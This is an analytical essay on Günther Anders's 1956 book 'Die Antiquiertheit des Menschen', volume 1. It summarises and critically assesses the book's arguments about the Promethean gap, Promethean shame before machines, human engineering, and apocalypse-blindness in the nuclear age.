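# Günther Anders's "Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen", volume 1 (1956): structure and central argument

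## The book, its thesis and its method of exaggeration

*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), by Günther Anders, is a book of philosophical essays on what modern technology does to the people who make it and live with it. Its central claim is that human beings can no longer keep up with their own products. They build things whose effects they cannot picture, feel or answer for. The subtitle places the book in "the age of the second industrial revolution", by which Anders means a period when the products themselves transform everyone, and no longer only the way factories make them. The University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, edited by Müller and Christian Dries, in December 2025. It is the first English translation, according to the publisher's announcement in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence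 of the Human* (2025).

Anders (1902–1992), born Günther Stern, studied with Martin Heidegger and took his doctorate under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He went into exile in Paris in 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936, where he found no academic post. *Die Aktualität der Antiquiertheit* (Morat 2006) reports that he supported himself there partly with factory work. His diaries from those years became the first material for the book, which he wrote after returning to Europe. He lived in Vienna from 1950.

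The book has a twenty-page introduction, three long essays, a short one and a thick section of notes. The essays, with English titles as listed in MNG Bookshop's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, are "On Promethean Shame", about people's embarrassment before perfect machines; "The World as Phantom and Matrix", about radio and television; "Being without Time", the short one, about Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*; and "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness". Anders moved philosophical argument into the notes wherever he could, and he warns that much of it is groundwork rather than commentary. Pollman reports in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that Anders called the book "cobbled together" in a letter to his friend Herbert Marcuse. Pollman finds its unity in Anders's method, which always starts from something opaque and unsettling in his own time.

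The Beckett essay seems to fit the book least well. Anders argues in it that Vladimir and Estragon, two tramps who wait for a Godot who never comes, are incapable of becoming nihilists. Because they stay, they conclude that they must be waiting, and because they wait, that there must be something to wait for. "Godot" is only a name for the mistake of taking a life that runs on without purpose for a life of waiting, so it is pointless to ask who he is. Since nothing the two do leads anywhere, time stagnates for them, and they push it along with little games such as taking a shoe off and putting it on again. They envy the master Pozzo and his slave Lucky, in whom Anders sees Hegel's master and servant, because those two at least drive each other forward. The essay is linked to the rest of the book by what it says about work. Anders thinks the tramps stand for millions of busy people who neither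 set nor see the goal of what they do all day, so that even activity has become a kind of passivity. He asserts this likeness more than he argues for it, writing that nobody will be able to deny it. The essay ends more gently than the others, with the thought that the clowns' sadness consoles and that warmth matters more than meaning.

### Devices as prior decisions

The introduction opens with a newspaper item about prisoners on death row, who are free to choose whether the beans in their last meal are sweet or sour. Anders compares them to television viewers, who are free to choose between watching a bomb explosion and a bobsleigh race. The choice is real, but it comes after the decision that matters, and he denies that switching off the set would undo that decision.

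Anders argues that devices are not means. A means is by definition chosen to serve a goal already set, but devices do not enter people's lives in that order. Each one works only together with others and creates a need for more. He thinks Americans are right to call certain goods "musts", because a household that gives up one of them disrupts everything the others support. He concludes that there are no single devices, only parts of one great device, and that this whole is the world in which people form their goals. He calls it a "prior decision" (*Vorentscheidung*), made before any individual decides.

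Anders's argument that devices are not means is more convincing for the whole system than for individual devices. A family that needs a car because shops and jobs lie along the motorway has not really chosen to drive, but it still uses the car to reach places it wants to go, and to that extent the car is a means by Anders's own definition. He gets from "no device stands alone" to "no device is a means" only by treating the system as the only thing that is real. The argument still supports the weaker claim that much about how people will live with devices is settled before any individual chooses.

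Anders therefore thinks the politics of the Cold War misses the main question, which is what technology has made, is making and will make of us before we can make anything of it, not what Washington or Moscow does with it. The weavers who once smashed machines were fighting a method of production that ruined them. The problem now is the products themselves, which affect everybody as consumer, user or potential victim. He writes that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one.

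Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from the left that Anders detaches technology from capitalism and leaves out competition, accumulation and the way capital shapes machines. The objection applies to the introduction itself, where the "musts" Anders cites as evidence of compulsion are goods that companies sell. Anders has good grounds for saying that the effects of the bomb cross every border and class, but this does not show that its causes do.

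Anders had already met a cruder criticism at a cultural conference. He described the worldwide flood of pictures and the craving for them, which he calls iconomania, without proposing a remedy, and a member of the audience called him a "romantic reactionary". Asked what he meant, the man explained that criticising such things disturbs industrial growth and sales, which must go forward, and so sabotages progress. To him, Anders was "romantic" because he stubbornly insisted on a humane concept of the human being. Anders answers that equating critics with reactionaries was a tactic of the National Socialists, who presented their movement as progress and its critics as grumblers. He adds that people everywhere keep silent for fear of being taken for machine-breakers, although the debate over abolishing the atomic bomb, by then ten years old, is already a debate about destroying a device.

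That answers the man's logic, but his remark about a humane concept deserved a fuller reply. In a 1929 lecture, as Zill (2015) relates in *Vom Verschwinden des Menschen*, Anders himself had described the human being as a creature without a fixed nature, which makes it unclear what technology could damage. The introduction begins to answer this problem, because Anders now stresses that people can remodel themselves far less freely than they remodel their surroundings. Technology would then do harm by overstraining a limited creature, whatever its essence may be.

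### The Promethean gap

Anders uses the term "Promethean gap" (*prometheisches Gefälle*, also translated as "gradient" or "discrepancy") for the distance, growing every day, between human beings and the world of their products. He lists four forms of it. The first is between making and imagining, since people can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot imagine what it would do. The second is between doing and feeling, since people can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn or repent on that scale. The third is between knowledge and conscience, for which the introduction gives no example. The last and widest is between the device and the human body, which was not made to fit the machine and lags behind everything else.

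In each case, one capacity lags behind another. Anders concludes that each of us is a loose column of beings of different ages, marching at different speeds.

In the essay on the bomb, Anders makes the definition more exact. Every faculty (making, thinking, imagining, feeling, taking responsibility) now has its own limit, beyond which it no longer registers an increase. People can kill tens of thousands without trouble, can picture perhaps ten dead, and can mourn or regret one at the most. Making and thinking can expand at will, imagination much less, and feeling hardly at all. Anders does not consider this unevenness a defect in itself and supposes that it may even be biologically useful. He sees danger when the differences grow so large that the faculties no longer have the same objects. He denies that this is only the familiar difference between abstract thought and concrete perception,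 because destroying a city is not an act of abstraction and the imagining people fail at is not an act of perception.

The figures of one, ten and ten thousand are rhetorical. Anders offers no measurements to support them, and his ranking of the faculties doesn't depend on them. His two definitions of the gap differ slightly. In the introduction, it is mainly a difference in pace between people and products. In the bomb essay, it is mainly a difference in size among one person's faculties, and the body is no longer on the list. The adjective "Promethean" applies to both, because Prometheus is the Titan who gave human beings fire, and Anders's basic point in both places is that our power to make things has outgrown everything else in us.

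Marxists had already described one such lag, in which ideas (the superstructure) trail behind changes in the relations of production (the base). Anders accepts this but considers it one case among many, since feelings, fears and bodies lag too. He also doubts that all of these will catch up. Some of the changes that the new products require may exceed what people can do, and he refuses to measure people against the tempo of production, which may itself be too fast. He therefore argues that philosophy must provide a critique of the limits of all human faculties, as Kant did for reason.

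The German title refers to this lateness. *Antiquiertheit* literally means "antiquatedness", which Pollman notes sounds unidiomatic in English, while "obsolescence" suits present-day worries about people whose skills nobody needs. English usage had not been settled, and *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists "antiquatedness", "outdatedness" and "obsolescence" among its keywords. The choice changes the emphasis, since "antiquated" describes someone behind the times, while "obsolete", as an essay on the website Political Theology explains, describes a thing that has lost its purpose. Because human beings normally decide what has a purpose, the essay continues, "the obsolescence of the human" suggests a world with no use for its own makers. Pollman is interested in the element of time that "antiquatedness" preserves. Anders's German supports both readings. He writes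 of stragglers with a bad conscience about their *Antiquiertheit*, and in a diary entry a few pages later he calls a man's clumsy hands *obsolet*.

Anders takes his example of the gap from the American press. During the war, a bomber pilot had unsuspectingly helped, as one of many, to devastate cities and whole countries. Afterwards he tried to trace what he had done and to become the person his deeds had made him, but he failed and fled to a monastery. A year later the papers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Anders considers this the classic testimony of someone trying in vain to catch up with himself, and he thinks the pilot speaks for present-day humanity.

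The case illustrates the thesis. The man had done the deed and knew the facts, but he still lacked something that he thought he ought to have. However, Anders gives no name, date or newspaper, and a religious vocation or plain guilt would also explain why the man entered a monastery. The story also counts against the most extreme reading of the gap, because a man completely cut off from his deeds would not have entered a monastery because of them. In the bomb essay Anders adds a pilot of the opposite kind. When an interviewer asked this man what he had been thinking about on his mission, he named the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders declares it unimportant whether the answer came from cynicism or naivety, but the difference matters a good deal to its value as evidence. A naive man would exhibit the gap, whereas a cynic might be hiding the feelings that Anders says are missing.

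### Starting from a television set

Anders knew that philosophers would find subjects such as television beneath them. He calls his procedure "occasional philosophy" (*Gelegenheitsphilosophie*), a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from something disquieting in the present. He has an imaginary "rigorist" object that philosophy deals with the general, with the whole or the ground of things. On this view, anyone who writes about television has already digressed by choosing the subject, and the writer's apparent digression into the nature of images in general is an act of repentance.

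Anders replies that nobody has ever obeyed this rule. Thinking has to be about something in particular, and merely staring at "the whole" would be mysticism. Nor can any philosopher say how specific is too specific. Hegel could hardly have explained why he included one event in his history of the world and left out another. Professors accept a philosophy of "the human", though humans are only one empirical species, but would doubt the seriousness of anyone who wrote a philosophy of the mosquito. People outside the profession, including Kierkegaard, Marx and Freud, took the really new steps. Anders says it makes little difference whether tomatoes count as fruit or vegetables, provided they nourish. Zill connects this with Anders's distrust of philosophical systems, which Anders later explained by saying that a system rests on a minimum of principles and excludes whatever does not fit them.

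The reply justifies Anders in starting with a television set, but not in drawing conclusions from it about the soul of an epoch. He can draw those conclusions only if the set is typical of that epoch, which is a factual question that an argument about the nature of philosophy cannot settle.

### Exaggeration and how to check it

In his second warning in the introduction, Anders says that some of his descriptions will look like exaggerations because they are. He compares exaggerating to using a microscope or telescope, since some things are invisible to the naked eye and we can know them only by enlarging them.

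The gap explains why people's inner lives should be among these things. If souls lag behind products, most of the changes under way in them are unfinished. Some traits exist only in outline. Other changes fail altogether, and an observer can infer them only from panic or other pathological behaviour. A faithful snapshot would show next to nothing. Anders therefore projects the direction in which he sees people changing and describes them as if they had already reached the end point, knowing that he is passing off caricatures as portraits. He adds that the age itself exaggerates, since "human engineering", the fitting of people to machines, already forces the change by extreme means.

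Anders's method of exaggeration is harder to check than the microscope to which he compares it. A microscope enlarges everything under the lens equally, and anyone who doubts the image can try a second instrument or an object of known size. Anders instead extends a tendency in the direction he takes it to be heading. If he has the direction wrong, the result is an equally sharp picture of something that is not happening. Including failed changes makes the method even harder to test, because if a tendency may leave no recognisable trace, clear signs confirm it but missing signs do not count against it.

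Anders gives a second, better defence at the start of the bomb essay. He argues that everyone plays the bomb down, so a truthful account must overstate it by as much as people usually understate it. This is at least a rule for how much to exaggerate, but applying it requires knowing the true scale of the subject. Physicists know much of this for a hydrogen bomb, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what television is doing to the soul, so the defence suits the bomb essay far better than the other two essays.

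Readers can partly test Anders's exaggerations themselves. They can remove the overstatement and see what is left. Without the phrase "speaks for present-day humanity", there is still an airman who could not take in what he had done. They can also ask what Anders would accept as a counterexample and, since the essays are now seventy years old, look for the tendencies he describes in plainer form. Anders proposes no such check in either of his defences.

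Political Theology's *Günther Anders as Prophet* defends him on other grounds, arguing that prophets and poets exaggerate but gain by intuition what they lack in analytic precision. But it also concedes that people recognise prophets only long after the fact. A reader in 1956 would therefore have had no way to tell a prophet from an alarmist.

Morat, writing fifty years later, complains that the exaggerations often make Anders's judgements seem one-sided and overstated, and weaken the observations they were meant to strengthen. His main example is a passage that presents life in a world of machines and media as "totally unfree". The complaint is fair by Anders's own standard, because Anders exaggerates to show which way people are moving, and "totally" describes a change that is already complete. Morat still thinks historians should look past the overstatement, because he finds many of Anders's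 observations about the early years of television astonishingly far-sighted.

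## Shame before perfect machines

"On Promethean Shame" opens with diary entries from Anders's years in California. On 11 March 1942 he took a guided tour of a technical exhibition with a man he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines began to run, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and held his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy tools into such company. Anders began watching only T. and concluded that he really was ashamed. He called the feeling "Promethean shame", meaning shame at the humiliatingly high quality of things people have made themselves. Müller (2016), in *Prometheanism*, translated the essay into English nine years before the rest of the book.

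According to Anders, T. was ashamed of his origin. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, whereas T. owed his existence to the blind, uncalculated and very old process of conception and birth. Anders contrasts him with the self-made man of the nineteenth century, who wanted to owe his existence to nobody but himself. Anders thinks people today would also like to be products, but only because everything manufactured seems to work better than they do. He describes humanity as a Prometheus who has won so completely that he now stands before his own machines and asks, "Who am I anyway?"

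### Three objections

When Anders read these entries aloud, one listener called the idea absurd, since people who build machines ought to be proud of them. Anders asks who these people are, and reckons that 99 per cent of his contemporaries built none of the machines in question. Factory workers did, but each does so small a part of the work that no finished product shows any trace of them. Everyone else sees the products as goods in shop windows, many too expensive to buy. People who see a computer at work for the first time whisper "My God, what it can do!" rather than congratulating themselves.

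This reply is convincing, but it requires Anders to give up part of his own definition, which described the shame makers feel before their own work. If most people did not make the machines and do not think of them as theirs, they feel inferior to something strangers made, which is a much more ordinary experience.

Another listener had never observed such shame, and Anders answers that this is to be expected. Shame usually arises between people, but here a person is alone with a thing, so no one else sees the shame. Ashamed people also try to hide, and because they cannot vanish, they become ashamed of their shame as well. To end this, they often act brazen or indifferent. His example is American love life, where he thinks people are so afraid of seeming puritanical that they wear bikinis.

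Although people do conceal shame, nothing could count as evidence against Anders here, as with his exaggerations, because a bashful visitor and a swaggering one would both confirm his theory. T. is also a poor example of someone alone with a thing. He was on a guided tour with Anders, who had stopped looking at the exhibits to watch him, and being watched could have made him lower his eyes.

The last objection was that Promethean shame is only "reification", the familiar complaint that modern society turns people into things. Anders replies that T. is ashamed because he is *not* a thing. T. has accepted that things are superior and has "deserted" to their side, and this judgement is now so natural to him that he experiences it as a feeling. Anders does identify something new here, because someone who suffers from being treated as a thing still has a standard to protest by, which T. has given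 up, if Anders has read him correctly.

Anders uses make-up as an example of people welcoming their own reification. "Girls", he writes, using the English word, would not dream of going out without it, because they feel presentable only once they have turned themselves into finished goods. Their fingernails must have the same dead polish as the devices they handle. He says that "naked" now describes a body nobody has worked on, even if it is fully dressed. In an endnote, he argues that make-up is more than adornment because it gives a living body the beauty of a manufactured thing instead of enhancing the body's own beauty.

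The passage treats women as a single type. Anders does not ask any woman why she paints her nails, and he does not discuss what men do to their own appearance. His remark that nails must be fit for the drawing room, the office and even the kitchen also suggests a simpler explanation, that women worry about how guests, colleagues and employers will judge them. He never considers what those people might do to a woman who came to work without make-up.

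### The body as a "faulty construction"

An American air force instructor told his cadets that the human being, measured against its tasks, was a "faulty construction". Anders cites the journalist Robert Jungk for the remark and says that only someone who already takes the machine as the standard can call a body badly constructed. An endnote adds a case from May 1956, when an American hydrogen bomb missed its target by six kilometres because the pilot had not operated a lever. General Thomas Power explained that such things happen when one deals with human beings. Anders thinks Power was treating the human being primarily as a source of error, not just observing that everyone makes mistakes.

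Anders thinks the instructor would call humans rigid and things adaptable, the reverse of what people usually tell themselves for consolation. Engineers rebuild their products every day, but the man who builds rockets has practically the same body as a cave dweller. On this view, things rather than people are now free, and a pilot who cannot survive the altitude his aircraft could reach becomes a "saboteur" of his own achievements.

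In another endnote Anders criticizes his own early view that human beings have no fixed nature. He had reached it by comparing them with animals, which he now thinks was the wrong comparison, because people live among light-bulb factories and radio sets, not among bees and crabs. He also mocks philosophers who contrast one species with all the others put together by imagining ants whose universities teach the distinction between "plants, animals and ants".

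The change of comparison is reasonable, but it does not show that things are free. Engineers redesign rockets, so the freedom Anders attributes to things belongs to the engineers, whose own bodies have changed no more than anyone else's.

Since people cannot rebuild their bodies, they try to extend what their bodies can endure. Anders calls this "human engineering". Experimenters find the point at which a body can only just bear some extreme condition, train the body at that point until the condition becomes a habit, and then push the limit a little further. For each kind of machine, they build a device that simulates the ordeal, such as a freezing installation, a low-pressure chamber or a centrifuge. Anders compares these experiments to the initiation rites by which a clan admits its young to adulthood, except that here the devices count as the adults. Critics used to complain that working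 conditions used the worker, whereas the volunteer in the centrifuge is unhappy that there are limits to how far he can be used.

Human engineering reverses the usual relation between supply and demand. Advertisers already manufacture people's needs, but the person still counts as the one who needs something. In human engineering, the device has the requirements and the person has to supply a suitable body. Whatever a device could do if people were fit for it comes to seem "due" (*fällig*), and Anders says that what is due now counts as what ought to be done. He finds the same attitude in people who resent protests against the hydrogen bomb.

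The rule describes a real temptation, but the evidence from flying is one-sided, because engineers also accepted the body's limits and changed the machine. Pressurised cabins let people fly high without changing their bodies. American engineers of the period also used the name "human engineering" for the opposite task of redesigning controls and instruments to suit their operators. Anders himself mentions that rocket builders send up recording instruments because nobody can go along.

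Anders objects to people altering themselves for the sake of their devices, taking the devices as their model and so giving up some of their freedom. He calls this attitude "hybrid humility", because it combines the enormous presumption of remaking a human being with the abject modesty of doing so for a machine. He explicitly denies that he objects to any tampering with human nature. He calls the person who holds that view a "metaphysical conservative" and says that no position is further from his own. He argues that nature itself produces mutations and does not seem to keep species fixed, and that even if species were eternal, their existence would not make them obligatory.

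This criterion is better than a ban on change because it would allow people to alter their bodies for their own purposes. But it relies entirely on the value of freedom, and Anders concedes on the same pages that freedom can no longer be given a metaphysical basis in Kant's way. He calls moral convictions "metaphysical cut flowers", which have no roots in the world and concern only human beings. He can still say that people lose freedom by adapting to machines, but he has little to say to someone who is content to lose it.

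### Spare men

The other human defect is that each person perishes and exists only once. A light bulb also burns out, but an identical bulb replaces it, and Anders asks whether the new bulb continues the life of the old one. He calls this "industrial reincarnation". He also gives the example of the Nazi book burning of 1933. The fire that destroyed the library of Alexandria consumed pages that existed nowhere else, but the pages students burned in 1933 had hundreds or thousands of other copies, so the books survived.

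People, unlike mass-produced goods, have no identical copies to replace them. As evidence that they are ashamed of this, Anders describes visiting a hopelessly ill man in a Californian hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could "preserve" him, as one preserves fruit. When Anders said no, the man added, "And spare men they haven't got either." He explained that there were spares for everything else, and his last words were, "Isn't it a shame?"

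Anders uses this story to show that he means shame literally, but it does not show that the dying man was ashamed. "Isn't it a shame?" is the ordinary English way of saying "Isn't it a pity?", and he may also have been joking. The story is moving, and it does show him using the language of the grocery and the repair shop to talk about death.

Anders accepts that employers, armies and advertisers already treat people as interchangeable, but he says that people are interchangeable only from the institution's point of view. Another worker can take over my job and even say "I am I", but he will mean himself. Humanists had always praised this irreplaceability, but Anders thinks that people now feel it as a disadvantage. He calls this feeling the "malaise of uniqueness".

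Anders's main evidence for this malaise is iconomania, the craving for pictures. A photograph gives people a spare copy of themselves. Film stars are the most successful at multiplying themselves this way, and Anders thinks the public worships them because they have entered the world of mass products. He sees no fundamental difference between an actress reproduced in thousands of pictures and a brand of nail varnish. Yet the pictures remain a substitute, because a photograph of a man is not another man in the way that a new light bulb is another light bulb.

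A more obvious reason for carrying photographs may be attachment to what is unique. Anders quotes an imaginary visitor from another planet who reports that everyone owns pictures of themselves "and their own", but a parent usually keeps a photograph of a child because no other child would do. Anders himself then weakens his claim considerably. He says it would be untrue, or at least a philosophical exaggeration, to claim that everyone shares the patient's wish for spare copies. People want to escape being only one, but they have no clear idea of being many, just as they do not want to die but cannot imagine living for millions of years. Pictures, which multiply people but leave them who they are, may even be the best solution.

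### The general and the electric brain

After these cases of anonymous people, Anders turns to a public figure, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. Anders writes that at the start of the conflict MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war, and that his superiors took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain". They fed the machine economic data and left out whatever nobody could quantify. Dead people and devastated countries therefore counted only as profits or losses, and the calculation left out whether the war would be just. Within seconds the machine calculated that the war would be a losing business. Anders considers the answer very fortunate, but he considers the procedure the worst defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had asked a thing to decide whether they should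 live. MacArthur left the army and became president of an office-machine company.

Anders states all this as fact, except for his explanation of why MacArthur took the job, which he marks as doubtful. He suggests that MacArthur wanted to avenge himself on machines by giving them orders. But the job may simply have been the best offer the general received, and Anders leaves open whether he has crossed from fact into science fiction, or rather "philosophy fiction". An endnote continues the story as a novelist might. MacArthur would discover that a company needs the verdicts of calculating machines as much as an army does, and his revenge would fail.

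The warning applies more to the part that Anders treats as certain. He gives no source for the machine's role, although he names one for the air force instructor. He also leaves out President Truman, who relieved MacArthur of his commands on 11 April 1951. Truman said publicly that MacArthur could not give wholehearted support to the policies of the United States and the United Nations. MacArthur had openly challenged the decision to keep the war limited, and he made his proposals for attacking China in the months after Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950, not at its beginning. Somebody in Washington may have run economic calculations on a computer, but that would not mean the computer made the decision, and the known quarrel between Truman and MacArthur explains the dismissal without it.

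MacArthur's new job, however, was real. In 1952 he became chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and owned the manufacturer of the UNIVAC computer. The coincidence is even more striking than Anders makes it, but it doesn't help explain why MacArthur lost his command.

Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* repeats the story on Anders's authority without questioning it. It also applies his argument to ChatGPT and spell-checkers, saying that people go blank in front of them and defer to whatever seems faster and more accurate. This fits Anders's fear that the electric brain would lead people to stop judging for themselves. But people can defer to a machine without being ashamed before it. The essay adds that deferring is easier, and someone who accepts a correction to save effort may feel relief rather than shame.

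### Shame before things without eyes

Anders has to define shame to answer the most serious objection to the term "Promethean shame", which is that people feel shame before someone whose gaze they fear. Machines cannot see, so on this view they cannot notice a human defect, let alone condemn it, and the term would be only a figure of speech.

Anders defines shame as a failed attempt to identify with oneself. An ashamed person finds that he is something which, in another sense, he is not. He cannot resolve this contradiction in either direction, so the shame does not end. He is also ashamed before an authority, from whom he turns away. Anders thinks the school of his teacher Husserl missed this because it studied how consciousness directs itself towards objects, whereas an ashamed person is mainly trying not to be an object for somebody else.

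Anders's example is a man with a hunched back. The man did not choose his back and regards it as something he merely has, yet he cannot escape being "the one with the hump". Anders argues that he is ashamed precisely because he cannot help it, although a moralist would tell him that this is why he need not be ashamed. Anders thinks people claim to be free and feel shame when they come up against the body, sex, family or origin they received without asking, which he calls their "ontic dowry".

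The conflict can also be reversed, so that a person is ashamed of being an "I". When a stranger asks a small child its name, the child hides in its mother's skirts. It has been living as part of the family and now has to step forward as an individual, which it can't manage. In the same way, a speaker facing a crowd is ashamed of standing out from it. Anders suspects that this kind of shame is the more basic one.

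The theory explains well why innocence is so little comfort to the ashamed. But it requires an authority before whom one is ashamed, so Anders still has to explain how machines, which have no eyes, can fill that role. He says that before people adopt any theory, they feel that the things they see can see them too. Everyone understands a poet who writes that the moon looks down on us, and it is oddly disturbing to remember that the mirror has never seen one's face. People feel ashamed first and then infer that the thing sees them, reasoning, "I am ashamed before what is superior to me, ergo it sees me."

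That may be how it feels, but it isn't proof, because the imagined gaze now depends on the shame it was meant to make possible. The moon's gaze also involves no judgement, whereas the people who look at the man with the hunched back have a view of how a human being should look. Anders could have given a better answer by using his remark elsewhere that the authority is often oneself. He compares the worker who fails at a machine to a loyal party member who judges himself from the party's point of view. Someone who has adopted the machine's standard can be ashamed without believing that the machine sees anything. Political Theology Network comes close to this in saying that Promethean shame needs no human or divine onlooker.

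### Jazz and the assembly line

The essay ends with two scenes in which people try to become part of a machine. In the first, they dance to jazz. Anders argues that jazz is "machine music" whose rhythm cuts up animal excitement as evenly as a stamping press, and that the dancers convert sexual energy into mechanical energy. Their faces go blank because a face is the mark of an individual. He calls the dance an industrial cult of Dionysus and reasons that people would not need such a ritual if they usually managed to become one with their machines.

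The passage relies on racial stereotypes. Anders puts phrases about "blood memory" and jungle drums in quotation marks and doubts that they explain the music, so he does not simply endorse them. But he then says that jazz expresses "not only" archaic dullness and howling sexual greed but always the machine as well, which keeps the stereotype as half of his own account. He names no musicians or pieces, and he does not mention improvisation or the Black Americans who created jazz. Improvisation, in which one player steps forward and plays something nobody has planned, is hard to reconcile with his description of jazz as music that abolishes the individual.

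The assembly line is much better evidence, and Anders had worked in Californian factories. A new worker has to concentrate as hard as possible on becoming automatic. A violinist also practises until the movements come naturally, but he makes the violin an extension of his body. The worker has to make himself an organ of the machine, and once he succeeds, he hardly exists as an "I". Anders adds in an endnote that the worker even loses his sense of time, so the end of the shift surprises him.

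Then the belt runs too fast, the worker's thoughts wander, or he has an itch, and he misses a movement. He notices himself only now, as the thing that failed. He cannot identify with this clumsy self, because a moment ago he was working as part of the machine, but he cannot disown it either, because the hands are his. This matches Anders's definition of shame. It is also the child's kind of shame, in which someone who belonged to a larger whole suddenly has to be an individual.

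Anders therefore rejects Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, whose hero is horrified that he keeps making machine-like movements after he has left the machine. Anders says the modern worker is horrified to have any self left over at all. Political Theology Network nevertheless uses Chaplin's worker to illustrate Promethean shame, understandably, since a man who cannot keep up with the assembly line is in the situation Anders describes. But Anders assumes that this man wants to become a better part of the machine, and a worker can be ashamed of a mistake while still hating the assembly line.

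Anders hardly mentions the other people in the factory. A worker who misses a movement may fear the foreman, or worry about the colleague down the line who will have to deal with the mistake. Dawsey extends his objection about capitalism to workers' shame, and the assembly line supports him, because a manager decides how fast the belt runs. A worker who knows this can be angry with the manager. Anders could answer that the shame comes before any such reflection, and people who have fumbled at a machine may well recognise the moment he describes. But his only evidence that it happens thousands of times a day is his own experience. He ends by saying that anyone who denies this shame does so because admitting it would make him blush, which would dismiss even a truthful denial from a worker who has never felt it.

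## The bomb, apocalypse-blindness and the book's reception

In the essay on the bomb, Anders asks why people who know that nuclear weapons could end humanity are not afraid. He calls this "apocalypse-blindness", the inability to grasp the possible end of humanity and to fear it adequately. He wrote for the general public because the bomb threatens everyone, not just academics. He says moral philosophers had always asked how people should treat one another and had taken for granted that people would continue to exist, which the bomb has made uncertain.

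Anders divides history into three ages and sums up each in a sentence. The first is "All people are mortal." In the Nazi death camps this sentence had become ridiculous. If the killers had hung it over the gas chambers in place of the sign reading "shower bath", Anders writes, prisoners and guards would have laughed scornfully together. The true sentence there was "All people are killable", and since the bomb it has been "Humanity as a whole is killable."

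The last step would not only kill more people but also leave nobody to remember them. Until then, people who expected to die, even violently, could still expect others to outlive them. Anders compares them to passengers who are famous on board a ship that nobody on land has heard of. Now the ship itself may sink, and he argues that with nobody left to remember, what has been would no longer differ from what never was. This goes too far, because an event still happened even if nobody knows of it. But everything people had hoped to hand on would be lost, which is enough for his argument.

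### Why the bomb is not a means

Anders defines a means as something that disappears into its end, as a road stops at its destination. The bomb cannot do this because it is "absolutely too large". Even its smallest effect would exceed any political or military goal, and it would probably destroy the people who set goals, and with them the practice of using means for ends. Only someone who wanted to destroy the world could sensibly call it a means. Even that person would have no reason to build more bombs, since the existing ones suffice and "dead" has no comparative. Anders illustrates this with a satirical tale about an official whose job is to increase the power of the hydrogen bomb every day. The official goes mad when he realises that every improved version has the same effect, the end of the world.

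This argument is better than the introduction's claim that devices in general are not means, because it rests on something particular to the bomb. But it depends on the scale of the war. American leaders used two atomic bombs to force Japan to surrender, and Japan did surrender, so a small number of bombs can serve a limited end, however one judges it morally. Anders also says that all experts agree the existing stock could destroy the world. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, in which leading scientists warned against nuclear war, said only that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly" end the human race.

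Deterrence is a harder case for him, since a government that deters an attack gets what it wants without exploding anything. Anders himself says that the bomb has been in constant use since the war as a means of pressure. He writes that merely possessing it is blackmail, and would be even if the owner were Saint Francis. He adds that the bomb cannot be aimed at an enemy alone, so its owners blackmail themselves as well. A defender of deterrence could accept all this and reply that the shared danger keeps both sides cautious. Anders has a better answer in his closing pages, where he says that the threat can only be postponed and will hang over every later generation, which means that deterrence would have to work for ever.

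Anders argues that nuclear tests are not experiments, because an experiment has to be sealed off from the world and no one can seal off a hydrogen bomb. He comments that nobody will claim the Japanese fisherman Aikichi Kuboyama died experimentally. Kuboyama died in 1954 after fallout from an American test reached his boat about 130 kilometres away.

### Smaller than oneself

Anders names the Promethean gap as the main root of the blindness and sums it up by saying that the human being is "smaller than itself". In his example, a person can kill ten thousand people, but imagine only ten dead and mourn only one. If an airman's victims increase from ten to ten thousand, the deed grows a thousandfold, but what he can picture and regret does not grow at all. Fear has the same limit. People can fear their own death, but sharing the mortal fear of ten others is too much for them, and at the thought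 of the apocalypse the soul "goes on strike".

Anders then makes the stronger claim that inhibition, fear and remorse shrink as deeds grow. The figures do not support this, because once a capacity for feeling reaches its limit, a larger crime would stir as much feeling as a smaller one. Anders gives no other evidence for a decline. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues later found some in experiments on charitable giving, where sympathy could weaken when the number of needy children rose from one to two.

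Anders argues that information does not help, because knowing the consequences of a nuclear war is closer to ignorance than to understanding. People even say "I know, I know" to avoid having to know any more. The president is no better off in this respect than the miner, so nobody is competent to control the bomb. People also do not notice that anything is wrong. Someone torn between duty and inclination at least felt the conflict, but faculties that have lost contact with each other no longer conflict, so the person feels at peace.

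Anders says he can find no fear of the bomb, not even as much as a flu epidemic would cause, and that the fashionable phrase "age of anxiety" only hides this. He doesn't say how he looked for it, and he doesn't accept mass campaigns against nuclear weapons as evidence that millions of people are afraid. Some calm people may also have trusted deterrence or given up hope. He gives a good reason for the slow reaction, which is that the bomb appeared just when millions of people could at last go to bed without fearing the police or an air raid. Morat notes that Anders himself was also slow to take in the threat.

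### Progress and the division of labour

Anders also gives the blindness historical causes, beginning with the belief in progress. For someone who thinks history improves by itself, nothing is truly bad, only not yet better, and the improvement never ends, so a "bad end" is unthinkable. Christians who expected the Last Judgement had at least learned to fear something total. Anders thinks the attitude outlasts the belief, so that even people who have given up on progress assume there will always be a future. He finds the same refusal to think of endings in American cemeteries, which put make-up on the dead and advertise their pretty locations like holiday resorts.

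Scientists, the one group Anders describes as alarmed, do not fit this explanation, because few professions had more reason to believe in progress. They fit better with his argument that people soon stop being concerned about things they can do nothing about. Many Germans probably knew of the killing installations but did not take the knowledge in, because acting against the installations was out of the question from the start. Atomic scientists had at least some influence over the bomb, which would explain why they could still be frightened by it.

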